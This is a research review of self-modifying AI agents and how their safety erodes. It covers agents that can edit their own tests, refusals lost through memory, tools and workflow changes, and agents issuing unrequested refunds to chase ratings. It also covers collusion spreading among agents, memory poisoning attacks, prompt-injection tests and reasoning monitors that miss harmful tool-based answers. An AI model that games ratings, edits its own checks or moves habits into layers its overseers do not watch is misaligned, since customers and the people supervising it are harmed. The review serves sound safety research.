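*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a system from September 2026 whose agents can edit the tests that measure their work. HADA designs programs that learn to solve optimisation problems, such as finding the settings that minimise a cost. A task agent edits the project's code, which includes the procedure that tests the finished program. A "hyper agent" edits the instructions of both agents, including its own. It may also edit the project directly, although Yu and colleagues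 say that it rarely does. Nothing in this suggests that the agents cheated.

| System | What the agents can edit | What stays outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools, workflow | Diagnosis, choice of parents, benchmark, model |
| Gödel Agent | The running program, including the improvement procedure | Goal, tasks, model weights |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Prompts, tools, memory, logging, the improvement procedure | Scoring, tasks, choice of parents, model |
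| HADA | Both agents' instructions and the project's code, including its tests | Choice of parents, number of rounds, model |

Zhang and colleagues point out that every system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, and they see moving it further outward as future work. They also warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. Where the boundary lies matters more than how much code the agent can edit. An agent that can rewrite 10,000 lines of its workflow but can't touch its permissions, logs or tests is easier to oversee than one that can change one line in each of those.

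### Undoing an edit in a running system

An overseer can easily return to an earlier version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by taking the old agent's code from the archive and running it with the same model. Removing one feature from a later agent is harder because other features may depend on it, just as skills may depend on other skills they call. For example, many of the later improvements on SWE-bench built on the new file-editing tool.

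An agent's source files may not match the code it is running. When a program starts, the computer loads its code into memory, and changing the files afterwards usually has no effect until the program restarts. Gödel Agent edits the copy in memory directly, so an overseer who compares its files with yesterday's version may find no difference even though the agent now behaves differently.

Modified code can also have effects that persist after the original code is restored. Suppose the refund agent edits its scaffold to start a separate background job that approves waiting claims every hour, and to raise the refund limit in a settings database. The overseer notices and restores the old source file, but the job keeps running and the limit stays raised. Restarting the scaffold might not stop the job, and it won't reset the database. Scaffold changes are typically easier to reverse than weight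 updates, as Ren and colleagues say, but this is clearest when the change consists only of text in a file.

EvoUndo, the system that Sah and colleagues published in August 2026, deals with this wider state. Besides prompts and settings, it covers the list of available tools, files, network connections and listeners, which are pieces of code that wait for an event such as a new message. For every modification m, it requires a procedure w that records what the undo will need, and an undo procedure u. If s is the state before the change, the state after the undo is

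ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), R(s))

R(s) is a list of everything the modification opened or created, such as a new network connection. The system needs this list because a record made beforehand can't contain something that didn't exist yet. The undo succeeds if ŝ matches s in every respect the system tracks.

When a modification raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, w only has to record the old setting. It must record this just before the change, because the timeout may have been 45 seconds on another copy of the agent.

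Changes to middleware, a chain of small programs that each request passes through in order, are harder to undo. The refund agent's chain might log the request, check for fraud and then enforce the payment limit. In the paper's example, a modification adds a rate limiter, which caps how many requests can pass in a given time, to the front of the chain. If another program has since been added ahead of the rate limiter, an undo that simply deletes the first program removes the wrong one and leaves the rate limiter in place. The system has to record which programs were in the chain and in what order, because order can matter. For example, a fraud check needs to run before the payment goes out.

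To test an undo, Sah and colleagues applied the modification and then the undo to a range of starting states, including some with unfamiliar settings or extra middleware. To pass, the undo had to work in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets. Of the language model's 600 modifications, 478 improved the agent. The undo failed for 197 of those 478, and the failures were spread unevenly across the types of change.

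| Type of change | Improved the agent | Of these, undo failed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 |
| Listeners | 100 | 9 |
| Files and connections | 61 | 35 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |
| Total | 478 | 197 |

The model wrote a working undo for every useful change to settings such as the timeout, but for only one of the 76 useful changes to middleware. Both kinds of change made the agent better at its task, so nobody could have told from the capability test that the middleware changes would be so hard to reverse.

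To find out whether the 197 failures were reversible at all, the researchers wrote an "oracle", a fixed program that uses no language model and has information the model didn't have. It records every part that the modification will change, then undoes the steps in reverse order. With the original set of undo operations, the oracle could reverse only 48 of the 197 modifications. That set had no way to record or restore the order of middleware, for instance. With a richer set, it reversed 191. The other six failed because the oracle misidentified a tool or a position in the middleware chain, so they may be reversible as well.

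Most of the failures therefore came from missing operations, and more attempts by the model couldn't make up for that. With the original operations and ordinary feedback, the model repaired none of the 197 failed undos. Those operations could handle 48 of them, and the model repaired 38 of these once the feedback showed exactly which parts of the state were still wrong. With the richer operations, it repaired 180 undos without such detailed feedback. An overseer who wants self-edits to be reversible should therefore provide ways to record and restore every part of the scaffold that the agent is allowed to change.

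Testing an undo more strictly catches more bad ones but also rejects some good ones. On 300 new tasks with the richer operations, the researchers varied how many starting states an undo had to handle before they accepted it. With two states, 16.8% of the accepted undos later failed on hidden states. With 20, none did, but the share of tasks that ended with a working undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. The stricter test seems better for the refund agent, because the shop loses one improvement if it rejects a good undo, but could be unable to remove a harmful change if it accepts a bad one.

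EvoUndo covers only the state it tracks, which excludes outside services and processes that the scaffold doesn't manage. Irreversible actions need another remedy. If the refund agent's edit had told the payment company to send its fraud alerts to a new address, restoring the scaffold would leave the alerts going there until someone contacted the company and changed the address back.

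## Safety before and after self-modification at each layer

Agents usually modify themselves to do better at their tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such changes also make agents less safe. They ran separate experiments on self-training, memory, tools and workflow, and they call the unintended harm they found "misevolution". Most of these agents had only practised ordinary tasks, unlike the models with emergent misalignment, which had learned from insecure code or bad advice.

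### Four experiments

The main self-training experiment used Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model writes coding problems for itself, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues gave four models 400 harmful requests before and after this training. For a general model with 7 billion parameters, the share of safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. For the other three, it fell by 5.7 to 7.8 percentage points.

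The researchers found only ordinary coding problems in one model's training material. Training the original model directly on the correct solutions, without the usual rewards, lowered its safe responses from 70.5% to 52.25%, while the usual method lowered them to 63.5%. An overseer who read those solutions would have found nothing to object to.

They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. The original agent refused harmful instructions, but the trained one began the task when a user asked it to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to startle viewers.

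In the memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it 160 different requests for malicious software. It refused 99.4% of them without its memory and 54.4% with it. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of the answers given with memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The prompt that introduced the memories also included an instruction to use strategies from earlier successes. That instruction may explain part of the drop in refusals, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

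An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote short case histories with customer ratings and gave them to seven models acting as agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One customer only asked about the exchange policy, but the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them. In one run with the histories, GPT-5 did this in 14 of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.

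For tools, the researchers used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but riskier, for example because the archive contained a path leading outside the intended folder. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, with an average of 65.5%. In 34.5% of the second tasks, the tool had a security flaw. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so reviewing only the tool would miss almost half of the failures.

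A tool that is adequate for one task can also be unsafe for another. In another case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients. The experiment didn't include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from reusing tools.

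The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's steps. AFlow started with an agent on Qwen2.5-72B that answered in a single step, and spent 20 rounds improving its score on short Python problems. In the winning workflow, the model writes three answers independently and then picks one. The share of the 160 malicious requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the last step favoured detailed answers. In one case, the agent chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message simulating the contact.

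| What changed | Agent | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | 400 harmful requests | 64.0% safe | 59.5% safe |
| Memory | Coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% refused | 54.4% refused |
| Tools | Agents on eight models | 25 pairs of tasks | Not measured | 65.5% unsafe |
| Workflow | Coding agent on Qwen2.5-72B | 160 requests for malicious code | 36.3% refused | 5.6% refused |

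### Gradual and sudden declines

Shao and colleagues also trained two models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested their safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, and no single step stood out as the cause.

In the memory test, a customer service agent dealt with 100 simulated customers and saved its experiences. The researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten customers. Its behaviour was stable through the first 50 customers but much worse after 60. Between those two tests, according to the logs, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

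An overseer who tested the refund agent once a month could notice a gradual decline before it became serious, but a single badly chosen reward could make the agent fail the day after it passed. If the agent modifies its memory, it would make sense for the overseer to run the tests whenever it saves a lesson about what earns good ratings. The overseer can at least see in the log which experience came before the change, whereas in self-training the damage is spread over many small updates.

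The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. The researchers drew a smoothed curve through the self-training results, which can hide sudden jumps. In the memory test, each query counted for ten percentage points, so a small change in behaviour could look abrupt.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models save experiences from harmless tasks to memory. When the agents kept learning as they worked, their compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at the start, then stayed high and rose somewhat further in longer runs. No model returned to its original level of safety.

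### Why harmless memories can cause harm

Zhao and colleagues, working independently of Shao's group, found that all seven models they studied became less safe on all three tests when given stored experience. For example, GPT-4o agents carried out 37% of harmful web tasks without stored experience and 50% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17% and 23%.

To test whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, close to where it had started, so the content of the memories mattered. The researchers read the cases that had become unsafe and found that most of the memories described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. Retrieving more of these memories at once made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

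Some of the loss in safety came from a gain in ability. In 39% of the household cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe, the memory mainly helped it write its actions in the right format. It had previously failed to do harm because it couldn't complete the task. Overseers therefore shouldn't treat every failed harmful action as a sign of good judgement, since the agent may succeed once it learns more.

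When agents also saved cases in which they had refused harmful tasks, they complied with fewer harmful requests but completed fewer ordinary tasks. A refund agent that remembers rejecting many fraudulent claims might similarly turn away honest customers.

### What simple remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy in each experiment that had a before-and-after score. They trained the self-trained model further on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. They told the agent with memory to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. In the last step of the workflow, they added a one-sentence instruction to avoid unsafe answers.

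| Experiment | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 3.25 of 4.5 (72%) |
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 12.5 of 45.0 (28%) |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 7.5 of 30.7 (24%) |

The safety loss from self-training seems the easiest to repair, but it was small to begin with. Out of 400 requests, the model gave 18 fewer safe responses after self-training, and the remedy recovered 13 of them. That remedy also used further training and human-labelled data, while the other two only added a few words to a prompt. The memory remedy didn't reduce the agent's coding ability, since the agent still solved 60% of 50 software problems.

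The researchers proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before each reuse, but they didn't test this. They did test a warning about code from outside. Without the warning, each of six models refused at most 7.28% of 371 software projects with hidden malicious code. When the prompt told them to refuse unsafe projects, the best of these models refused 69.0%.

Restoring a saved copy of the original agent would recover all the lost safety but discard what the agent had learned. The coding agent's memory had raised its success rate from 46% to 60%, and the new workflow had raised accuracy on the Python problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. The remedies are useful if they let an overseer keep such gains, but so far they also leave much of the added risk in place.

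### Why the results do not rank the layers

The 4.5-point drop for weights and the 45.0-point drop for memory aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different models and different harmful requests. When the researchers gave a self-trained coding model the same 160 malicious requests as the memory and workflow agents, its refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. That is 49 fewer refusals, the same decrease as for the workflow agent.

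The starting points also differed. The workflow agent refused only 36.3% of requests at first, so its refusal rate couldn't have fallen by 45 points. The memory agent's rate fell more, but it still refused a larger share of requests afterwards than the workflow agent had before any change. The amounts of change also have no common unit, since 20 rounds of workflow search, three rounds of saved strategies and a course of self-training aren't equivalent.

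Shao and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by giving the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, either a memory or a new workflow. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9% with the memory and from 36.3% to 5.6% with the workflow. Which change did more harm depends on the measure. The memory lowered the refusal rate more, by 34.4 points against 30.7, while the workflow raised the rate of successful attacks more, by 28.7 points against 21.9. Shao and colleagues conclude that the workflow did more harm. The starting refusal rates also differ by ten points for the same model, which suggests that the surrounding prompts influenced the results.

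The study did not test standing instructions separately. Its four categories cover the weights, two parts of the memory and skill layer, and the scaffold. A complete ranking would also need a test of the prompt layer.

### Eleven newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. It shares several researchers and much of its method with the earlier study, so it shows whether the problem persists in newer models but isn't an independent check.

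The memory test again had 40 cases, ten in each of the four fields. Averaged over all models and fields, unsafe responses rose from 12.5% to 66.4% when the models received the case histories. In customer service, 10 of the 11 models behaved unsafely in at least 90% of cases. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from zero to 100% in that field but stayed at zero in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without the histories.

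That result doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safe in general. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made it less safe, and it behaved unsafely in 40% of Liu and colleagues' tool tests. Liu and colleagues' memory test, like Shao and colleagues' main test, used prepared histories, so it shows how models react to a misleading record of success but not how often real agents build one up.

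Telling the models to be careful with their memories lowered the average unsafe rate from 66.4% to 53.2%, which again recovered about a quarter of the loss. The effect varied widely across models and tasks. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. The warning raised two other models' rates in sales by 20 percentage points. So an overseer would have to test even a sensible warning on each model and task.

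Agents that reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases, or 43.3% on average. That average is lower than the earlier 65.5%, so newer models may be more careful, though each model faced only 25 cases. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-modification, but they count a failure only when an agent reuses a stored tool, which an agent without stored tools can't do.

Reminding the agents about security helped much more with other people's code than with their own. The reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects from 86.2% to 3.1%, but its rate of unsafe reuse of its own tools was still 40%. This may be because a malicious project contains harmful code that the agent can detect, while a tool can be harmless until the agent uses it on the wrong task.

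### Experience that overrides training

Developers often train a model to prefer certain behaviour before they release it. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training lasts when agents learn from rewards after release. The title is their term for when an agent abandons its trained preferences because other behaviour earns more reward. In their experiments, the weights stayed fixed, and the agent's context contained a record of earlier choices and rewards.

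In the first experiment, an agent solved maths problems either by writing code, for which it lost 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, for which it lost 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, so the net score was 1.0 with reasoning alone and 0.5 with code. After up to five rounds of easy problems, the agent faced a hard one that often required code. Han and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-4B and two versions of it trained to use code when appropriate, one using pairs of better and worse answers and the other using rewards.

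| Version of Qwen3-4B | Code use at start | Code use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions began with higher accuracy than the original and ended with lower accuracy. By the end, the version trained with rewards also used code less than the original did. A few easy successes thus cancelled the benefit of the training. The figures show no clear tipping point. Code use in the version trained with rewards fell by 15.9 points in the first round and by 4 to 9 points in each later one.

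A refund agent could learn the same lesson if it skipped the fraud check on a series of honest claims and saved time on each. It would then be less likely to run the check on a dishonest claim. The preference in the experiment came from the record in the context, so starting without that record restores the original behaviour.

The second experiment shows something closer to a tipping point. In each round, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to join in what Han and colleagues call collusion, then saw everyone's choices. If enough agents joined, all eight gained. Otherwise, those who had joined lost money. When two or four participants were enough, early successes led more agents to join. In one run with a threshold of four, the number joining rose from five to seven and then eight. When success required six or eight, early failures usually led agents to stop joining, and collusion died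 out.

Prior training against collusion reduced it at first. With a threshold of four, the rate was 76.8% for the original model and 35.7% for the version trained with rewards, but it climbed again over three rounds. The collusion was harmless in the published example, where agents chose whether to invest in a shared fund. But the experiment shows that a choice can spread through a group despite training against it, and a harmful choice might spread in the same way.

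In a third experiment, experience did not override the training, at least over six rounds. Two groups of agents bargained over a number, such as a city's noise limit, with one group assigned to raise it and the other to lower it. As the rounds went on, untrained agents made more proposals that went against their own side, while trained agents seldom did.

### Evidence on standing instructions

Liu and colleagues also tested a file of standing instructions that an agent had rewritten, and here safety didn't decline. They let OpenClaw agents edit their SOUL.md files during 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one rewritten file to four models and tested each on 30 web pages with hidden instructions, such as one telling the model to reveal its access keys.

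Attacks succeeded less often with the rewritten file on all four models. On Qwen3-32B, 10 of the 30 attacks succeeded instead of 16, and on DeepSeek-V3.2, four succeeded instead of seven. One fewer attack succeeded on each of the other two models. The agents may have learned caution from what they read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety and 12 discussed attacks. But all four results depend on one agent's file, and a different forum might have taught that agent to be more trusting.

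*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) found more harm from changes to standing instructions. The benchmark gives a personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first works on ordinary tasks and may change only its standing instructions, only its memory, or only its tools and skills. The researchers then prevent further changes and test it on other tasks. They did this with three models and paired each changed agent with an unchanged one.

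| What the agent could change | Tests failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 93 of 240 | 38.75% |
| Memory | 89 of 240 | 37.1% |
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 | 55.8% |

Standing instructions often failed because the agent had written an "always" rule that overrode an earlier safety rule. Memories lost the details of when a fact applied. One agent wrote a tool that removed private information only if the caller asked it to. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent succeeds at a task unsafely and saves the method as a skill.

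The unchanged agents failed none of the 720 tests, but this results from how the researchers chose the tests. A program rewrote each test up to five times, looking for versions that the changed agent failed and the unchanged one passed. Across all 3,435 versions it tried, changed agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and unchanged agents 833 times (24.3%). In 242 cases, only the unchanged agent failed. The eight-point gap between the failure rates may still be too large, because the program was searching for tests that would produce it.

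Das and colleagues criticise Shao and colleagues for comparing overall scores without tracing individual failures to particular changes. Their own comparison of paired agents does trace individual failures, but only to the whole series of changes. To attribute a failure to a single note or tool, they would have to remove just that item and rerun the test.

SEABench is the fairest comparison of these three kinds of change so far, because it uses the same models and general set-up for each. Tools and skills had the highest failure rate overall, but the order varied between models. When agents could change only their memory, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%. An overseer therefore can't assume the riskiest layer for one model will be the riskiest for another.

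The researchers also tried to catch unsafe answers by monitoring Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools and skills. In those cases, the reasoning could look harmless because the fault was in the tool the agent called.

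## Changes that pass from one layer to another

In most of the before-and-after tests, researchers changed one layer and then checked for harm. An agent in regular use can carry the same lesson through several layers in a month, and repairing one layer leaves the others unchanged.

### One lesson in five places

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent about the exchange policy. The agent refunds the purchase without being asked, and the customer gives it five stars. That evening, the agent saves the note "refunds earn high ratings". After a few similar cases, it adds "when a customer seems unhappy, offer a refund early" to its standing instructions. Later it writes a skill that issues a refund whenever a message contains certain angry words. At the end of the month, the agent's vendor fine-tunes its shared model on the best-rated conversations, many of which end in a refund.

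| Where the lesson is | What a reviewer could see | What an undo there would miss | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An unrequested refund, then a high rating | The payment and anything the agent has already saved | One customer and the shop |
| Memory | A short note that is true of the cases behind it | Refunds already paid because of the note, and any rule based on it | Customers whose cases bring up the note |
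| Standing instructions | Ordinary advice on service, with no mention of ratings | The note, from which the agent could write the rule again | Every customer of the shop |
| Skill | Exactly when the code pays, but not why | The rule, the note and copies that other agents have installed | Customers of every agent that uses the skill |
| Training data and weights | Thousands of polite conversations, each with a defensible refund | The note, the rule, the skill and the conversations | Every shop that uses the model |

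As the lesson passes from one layer to the next, it loses the details that would give a reviewer reason to doubt it. The log shows that the customer never asked for a refund, but the note omits this. The rule also omits the ratings, so a reviewer who reads only the rule can't tell where it came from. Meanwhile the lesson gains influence, starting as a note that a search may or may not retrieve and ending as code that pays out money.

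### Reviewing each move

Chen and colleagues propose examining each of these moves, which they call transitions, as well as the stored items themselves. They write a transition as

(s, ℓ, σ) → (s′, ℓ′, σ′), by operation a under condition c

Here s is whatever holds the influence, such as a note or a skill, ℓ is its safety attributes, including its source, scope and permitted uses, and σ is the surrounding session or deployment. The condition c authorises the move. The operation a can be add, abstract, activate, modify, forget, propagate or migrate. To propagate an influence is to copy it to a new place, such as another agent's memory. To migrate it is to give it a different kind of authority, as when a note becomes a rule. A single move can both propagate and migrate an influence.

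When the refund agent turns its note into a rule, s changes from a memory entry to a standing instruction. The note's attributes should have limited it to evidence about a few customers, but the rule applies to every customer and reads as an order. Nobody authorised this change, so c is not satisfied. Chen and colleagues ask which attribute the move failed to preserve, where the failure becomes visible, and what could contain or repair it. Here, the move lost the note's narrow scope. The failure becomes visible when a customer who only complained about a late parcel gets a refund. A repair has to cover both the rule and the note.

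They also set four conditions for promoting a lesson to a more lasting or powerful role:

- The controls on the agent authorise the new role.
- The safety attributes that matter still hold in the new setting.
- The agent has not discarded evidence against the lesson.
- An overseer can still trace the new item back to its source.

The refund rule fails the first condition however good the ratings are, because a happy customer can't authorise the agent to spend the shop's money. It also fails the third condition if the agent ignored customers who gave five stars after getting a quick answer and no refund.

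The successes behind a lesson may be fake. In PoisonedEvolution, an attack described in the survey, the attacker can contribute records of tasks but can't edit the agent's skills. The records make a harmful behaviour look common and useful, so the agent writes it into a skill itself. A few customers acting together could do the same to the refund agent by giving it five stars after every refund.

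A harmful promotion can also go unnoticed because nothing has triggered it yet. In SkillMisevo-Bench, another study in the survey, all 21 agent configurations wrote unsafe skills. Of these, 19 later retrieved unsafe skills, and 15 still did harm in a fresh session. A configuration that did no harm may never have retrieved or run the unsafe skills it wrote.

Text can gain authority without a change in wording, and a reviewer who compares the old and new wording would miss this. Two further studies describe scaffolds that rebuild the context for a new model call and give low-authority text, such as a tool's output, the authority of a user's or developer's instruction. One of them also covers text that passes from a single session into files for a whole project.

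Permissions can also go out of date. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Zhang and Zhang that gives every permission two limits: which changes to the agent leave it valid, and the most it can ever allow. Suppose that in January the shop let the agent pay refunds of up to $50, and in March the agent rewrote its refund rule. A $30 refund is still under the $50 limit, but the shop gave permission when the agent had a different rule.

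An overseer can use this analysis to decide what to record, but summaries will still leave gaps in the records. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have no general test for whether an influence removed from one layer has reappeared in another form. They suggest repeating the behavioural tests after a repair and checking the records of where each item came from, instead of searching for the old wording.

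### Restoring a self-description but keeping the memories

In April 2026, Tallam published a small experiment on whether a change to an agent's self-description would pass into its memory. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description had instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while an edited version had instructions to be concise and decisive and to keep caveats to a minimum. With the edited version in place, Tallam repeatedly sent the agent messages from a user who valued speed over completeness, and the agent decided what to save in memory.

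Tallam then compared four conditions on five tasks in which important information was missing. The agent had to advise on:

- rolling out a security patch that might break a customer's system
- handling a suspicious payment
- telling a customer about a possible data breach
- approving a contract with a vague clause
- releasing a barely tested fix

A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. The trait score measures how strongly an answer showed the decisive style of the edited description.

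| Self-description | Memories | Trait | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Saved | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the original self-description lowered the trait score only from 7.0 to 5.4. To measure how much of the change remained, Tallam divided the remaining difference from the baseline by the full difference:

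H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the ratio depends on which scale is used. The agent's answers also no longer matched its self-description file. An overseer who read that file would have expected a cautious agent.

The numbers are rough. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with one answer per task, and Tallam gives no margin of error. The agent and the judge came from the same model family. The judge's input also included the current self-description, which could have affected its scores. Tallam calls the evidence preliminary.

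The experiment demonstrates an incomplete rollback, not the irreversible change that Tallam's term "ratchet" suggests. The memories were kept on purpose, and the user behind them had asked for the style that the agent later showed.

Tallam could have distinguished an incomplete rollback from an irreversible change by adding a fifth condition that restored the original self-description and also removed the memories. The weights never changed, so this would have put the agent back in its starting state, and its trait score should have returned to about 2.0. A score that stayed near 5.4 would mean that the change was stored somewhere else.

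The experiment also lacked a condition in which an agent with the original self-description received the same user messages. Those messages asked for speed, so that agent might have saved much the same notes. If it also scored about 5.4, the user's requests would explain the remaining shift, even if nothing had passed from the self-description into memory. Tallam also argues that rollback becomes less effective the longer a change has been in place. The experiment didn't test this, which would have required restoring the self-description after different delays.

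In a different experiment, erasing a lesson from an agent's memory did remove the ability it had learned. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and kept notes on what they learned. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, but one agent discovered that it could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough, and it built six towers on average. After the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its memory files, it built two, and its scores on three other goals didn't change.

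Removing most of the text may not be enough. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how stored preferences change the settings agents choose for tool calls. The effect could be almost as large when a small share of the memories was biased as when all of them were. The preferences reached the model as instructions, without the context that would have shown they were irrelevant. An overseer who deletes nine of the refund agent's ten notes about ratings might therefore see little improvement.

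### When memories become weights

Had Tallam's agent also trained on its conversations, deleting the memories might not have restored its behaviour. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, built a system that moves lessons from memory into weights on purpose. It stores records of an agent's attempts, along with demonstrations by a stronger model, and sorts them by skill. It trains an adapter on the records for a skill if the agent already performs the skill well or has enough successful demonstrations of it. Then it tests whether the agent still needs those records, and withdraws them only if

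A(weights) − A(memory) ≥ δ and A(weights) > α

A(weights) is the trained model's score without the records, and A(memory) is the original model's score with them. The margin δ can be slightly negative to allow a small loss, and α is a minimum score.

In a test on questions that require several facts, three of five skills passed, and the system withdrew 331 of 600 records from retrieval. The agent then scored 70.9 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, compared with 71.1 when it kept all the records and 67.6 when 331 records were withdrawn at random.

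The system is meant to reduce how much an agent has to retrieve, so Yang and colleagues count this as a success. It also means that if an overseer deletes a record after training, the lesson may still affect the agent almost as much as before. The evidence about an agent's own experience is weaker, because 584 of the 600 records came from the dataset's official training answers and only 16 were original records.

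ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks used to test Reflexion, comes closer to an agent's own work. An ordinary agent solved 57.0% of the tasks. With access to the stored records, the untrained model solved 82.1%. A model trained on the records and then denied access to all of them solved 85.1%. The full system, which combines training with some retrieval, solved 90.3%. Here too, some of the training material consisted of demonstrations by a stronger model.

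Harmful lessons can reach the weights in the same way. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) warns that if a system trains on tampered records, an attack on the agent's context becomes an attack on its weights. The paper recommends recording where each training example came from, keeping old checkpoints and blocking updates that lower test scores. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, a bad lesson could reach the weights on the day it arose. Filtering out conversations that mention refunds might not stop it, because of subliminal learning.

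Information can also return from the weights to memory. If the refund agent's notes are gone but its weights still make it favour refunds, it may write the same notes again. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026). They tried to make a medical agent forget 100 exam questions by clearing its memory, retraining its weights or doing both.

| What the researchers changed | Accuracy on the questions to forget | Attacker's score |
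|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

The attacker's score measures how well someone could tell from the model's behaviour which questions it had trained on, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Changing both layers worked best, though on accuracy it was barely better than changing the weights alone. A medical model can answer many exam questions from general knowledge, so the remaining 73.0% doesn't mean that most of the questions stayed in the agent. The researchers illustrate information returning to memory only with a case study, and the table doesn't show it. Their method clears the memory first so the agent can't retrieve the unwanted material while its weights are changing.

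A second study of forgetting is harder to interpret. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, trained models to forget facts about invented authors and then gave them a memory store. One model's score on the forgotten facts rose from 16.8 to 30.1. This may not mean that memory restored what training removed, because according to a note in the paper, the store held no record of the forgotten subject. The model's score on facts it was supposed to keep also rose, from 19.1 to 48.8, so the memory may just have helped it answer questions of that kind.

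### Whether watching one layer moves changes elsewhere

If an overseer reviews only the refund agent's standing instructions, the agent's habits might move into its notes or weights. Tallam argues that this will tend to happen whenever the same behaviour is easier to produce through a less visible layer. The agent doesn't have to intend it. Even if the overseer rejects every rule about generous refunds, customers still give high ratings when they get refunds. Any process that keeps whatever raises ratings will then keep the habit of giving generous refunds in the notes or weights, where nobody rejects it. The standing instructions would look stable, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the agent was stable too.

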